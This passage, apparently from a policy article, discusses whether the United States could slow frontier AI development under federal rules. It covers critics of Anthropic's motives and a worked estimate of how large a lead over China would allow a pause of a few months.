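Congress may be more receptive. Democrats take control of it in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for new restrictions. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, so states could keep acting if Congress failed to act.

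Opponents also suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Other critics say instead that Anthropic is behind schedule and wants the law to make its competitors wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that expensive rules would protect the largest companies, and that Amodei says little about who would oversee the regulator.

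These are reasons to give the decisions to an independent agency and apply the rules only to frontier developers, but they don't affect the estimate of how far the United States could slow down.

### How large a lead would be enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should increase its lead first, because it would then be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation, because people who fear losing can always find a new reason to think China is about to win.

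Qian gives several examples of weak reasons:

- **Talent.** A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without advanced chips.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

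She thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. She is probably right if the slowdown lasts a few months, which is too short for electricity to make up for missing chips. Over several years, though, cheap power and more engineers could help China a good deal, especially if it learned to make better chips.

A government could set a threshold for the lead it needs before slowing down, based on how long a delay it wants, how much the delay would also slow China, and how much lead it wants left. Suppose it wants companies to slow down by three months, expects China to slow down by half as much, and wants to finish three months ahead. It would need a lead of 4.5 months (3 + 0.5 × 3). The present lead of about six to ten months, including unreleased models, is enough. If China didn't slow down at all, the government would need a six-month lead, which is at the bottom of that range.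 People could disagree about how much lead to keep.

A good reply to Qian is that a larger lead gives a government more choices, even if nobody names a threshold. IFP wants to extend the lead to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research. In the formula above, an extra month of lead allows at least one more month of delay, and two if half the delay also affects China. But the government would still have to decide to use the extra lead that way.

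How the United States widens its lead also matters. IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and help companies stop distillation, which would slow China without speeding up American research. Qian notes that the other way to widen the gap is to advance American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement. Doing that to make pacing safer would speed up the process Amodei wants to slow.

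Other critics think it is a mistake to ask about the size of the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to be strong enough to defend themselves. But he doubts that a small advantage in the best models would bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If he is right, a few months' delay at the frontier would do the United States little harm, even if China caught up. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh these other factors.
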